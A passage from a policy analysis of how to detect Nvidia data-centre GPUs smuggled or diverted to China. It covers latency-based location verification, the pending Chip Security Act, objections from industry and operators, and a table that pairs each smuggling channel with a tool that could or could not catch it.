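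- The GPU needs time to sign. Every extra millisecond makes it look up to 150 kilometres further away.

All these errors can make a GPU in Malaysia fail the test, but they can't make one in Shanghai pass it. A server close to the data centre reduces the false alarms, and using several servers narrows down where the GPU could be, because it must be within range of all of them.

The test's reliability depends on how well the chip protects its secret key, because anyone who copied the key could have another machine near the server answer in the chip's place. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs since the H100 have such a key so that customers can check that a rented machine is genuine and has not been altered. A100s were not designed for this use, so the test would probably not work on much of the older smuggled stock.

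The test is also harder to use near China. Taipei is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese coast, so a server there could rule out China on its own only if it got a reply in little more than a millisecond. The test is much easier to use in Malaysia and Singapore, where most of the suspected diversion happened.

A GPU in China that its owner keeps offline won't reply to the test. As with Fleet Intelligence, the test would detect it only if somebody had a list of the chips that should reply. Even then, it would reveal a diverted chip weeks after the event, too late to recover it but in time to stop the next order.

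### The Chip Security Act

As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on controlled chips before export. The mechanism could be software, firmware or hardware. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had moved to an undeclared place or user. The bill leaves many details to the department, including how accurate the location check must be and how often it must run.

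The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a group of export-control bills, including some on advanced chips, on 22 April 2026. The Korea Times lists the Chip Security Act among those still before Congress on 3 December, with support from both parties, and reports that lawmakers want to act before the end of the year. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced. The AI Overwatch Act, also pending, would let Congress review and block licensed chip sales to China, but it would do little against smuggling because smugglers do not apply for licences.

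### Objections to tracking and tighter controls

The chip industry mainly objects that the Chip Security Act would require untried technology. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, opposes blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warns of complexity and cost. This is a good argument against requiring new circuits within 180 days, because designing a chip takes years, but it is much weaker against software that uses keys already in the chips, which the bill would allow.

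The servers would cost $10 million a year for fifty sites, assuming $200,000 per site. That is the price of about 330 H200s at $30,000 each. Investigating false alarms would probably cost more. If 1% of a million GPUs missed their monthly check, somebody would have to account for 10,000 chips, although most would be in a few buildings with a broken connection or a delayed opening. A small trial in Malaysia and Singapore would show the actual false alarm rate before Congress or BIS required the check everywhere.

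Operators also worry about privacy. Reports on how hard each GPU is working could reveal a customer's business, and a foreign government may not want an American company collecting them. Location checks don't need this usage data. An 8-millisecond reply shows that a chip exists and is within 1,200 kilometres, and the owner has already given the seller a far more precise location. The rule could require only the serial number, the signature and the reply time, and leave the rest optional.

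Security is a more serious concern. Any program that runs on every server and connects to outside networks is a target for hackers, and a flaw in it would affect thousands of machines at once. Critics also fear that a government able to locate a chip will next want to switch it off. Nvidia says that its GPUs have no kill switches or back doors. A location check needs neither, because the chip only has to sign a number. Independent researchers should be able to inspect the code, and the check should not be able to change anything on the machine.

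The fear of lost sales has some basis. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, shortly after American lawmakers proposed location tracking. Buyers elsewhere might also prefer a chip that doesn't report to the United States. But in five countries these buyers now need a licence, and waiting several months for one is probably a greater burden than sending a signed reply once a month. BIS could encourage operators to accept the check by approving their licences faster.

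Huang also argues against restrictions more broadly, telling senators that America is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology. Nvidia has long warned that controls push Chinese customers towards Chinese chips. The warning has some merit, since a Chinese chip designer gains when its main competitor disappears from the market. But Beijing's own limits on licensed chips also push customers towards Chinese ones, so looser American rules would not necessarily restore Nvidia's sales.

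Prices suggest that Chinese chips are far from fully replacing American ones. Buyers would have no reason to pay dealers several times the American price for a B300 server if Chinese chips could do the same work at a normal price. High prices do give Chinese manufacturers more reason to improve, but that is an argument about whether to restrict the chips at all. Someone who accepts the restriction has little reason to want smugglers to collect the markup.

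### Matching tools to channels

The table assumes that each tool is in place and in use, but location verification is not yet compulsory and nobody keeps a complete record of serial numbers. The table includes renting, which is not smuggling, because it gives Chinese companies the same computing power.

| Channel | A tool that could detect it | A tool that could not, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Working chips written off in a Chinese factory | Serial numbers matched against a witnessed scrap count | Export licences, because the board is sold inside China without another declared export |
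| Chips in travellers' luggage | Rewards for tips from couriers or distributors | End-use checks, because nobody has declared a user to visit |
| Front companies in the United States | Export filings compared with bank records | The five-country licence requirement on its own, because the first sale is domestic |
| False labels and shipping papers | Informants, then trackers in suspect shipments | Licences, because the papers say none is needed |
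| Resale through a third country | Customs records compared at both ends; location verification | Opening crates at an American airport, because the contents match the papers |
| Company insiders and sham users | Serial numbers read from running servers by an independent inspector | Signed end-user certificates, because the signatories are part of the scheme |
| Data centre operators who remove chips | Monthly location checks with a list of every GPU sold | A single visit, because the chips may leave the next day |
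| Dealers inside China | A serial number traced back to the first buyer | BIS visits, because officers cannot inspect a dealer there without Beijing's consent |
| Renting to Chinese companies abroad | The customer records that the data-centre requirement demands | Location verification, because the chip is exactly where the papers say it is |
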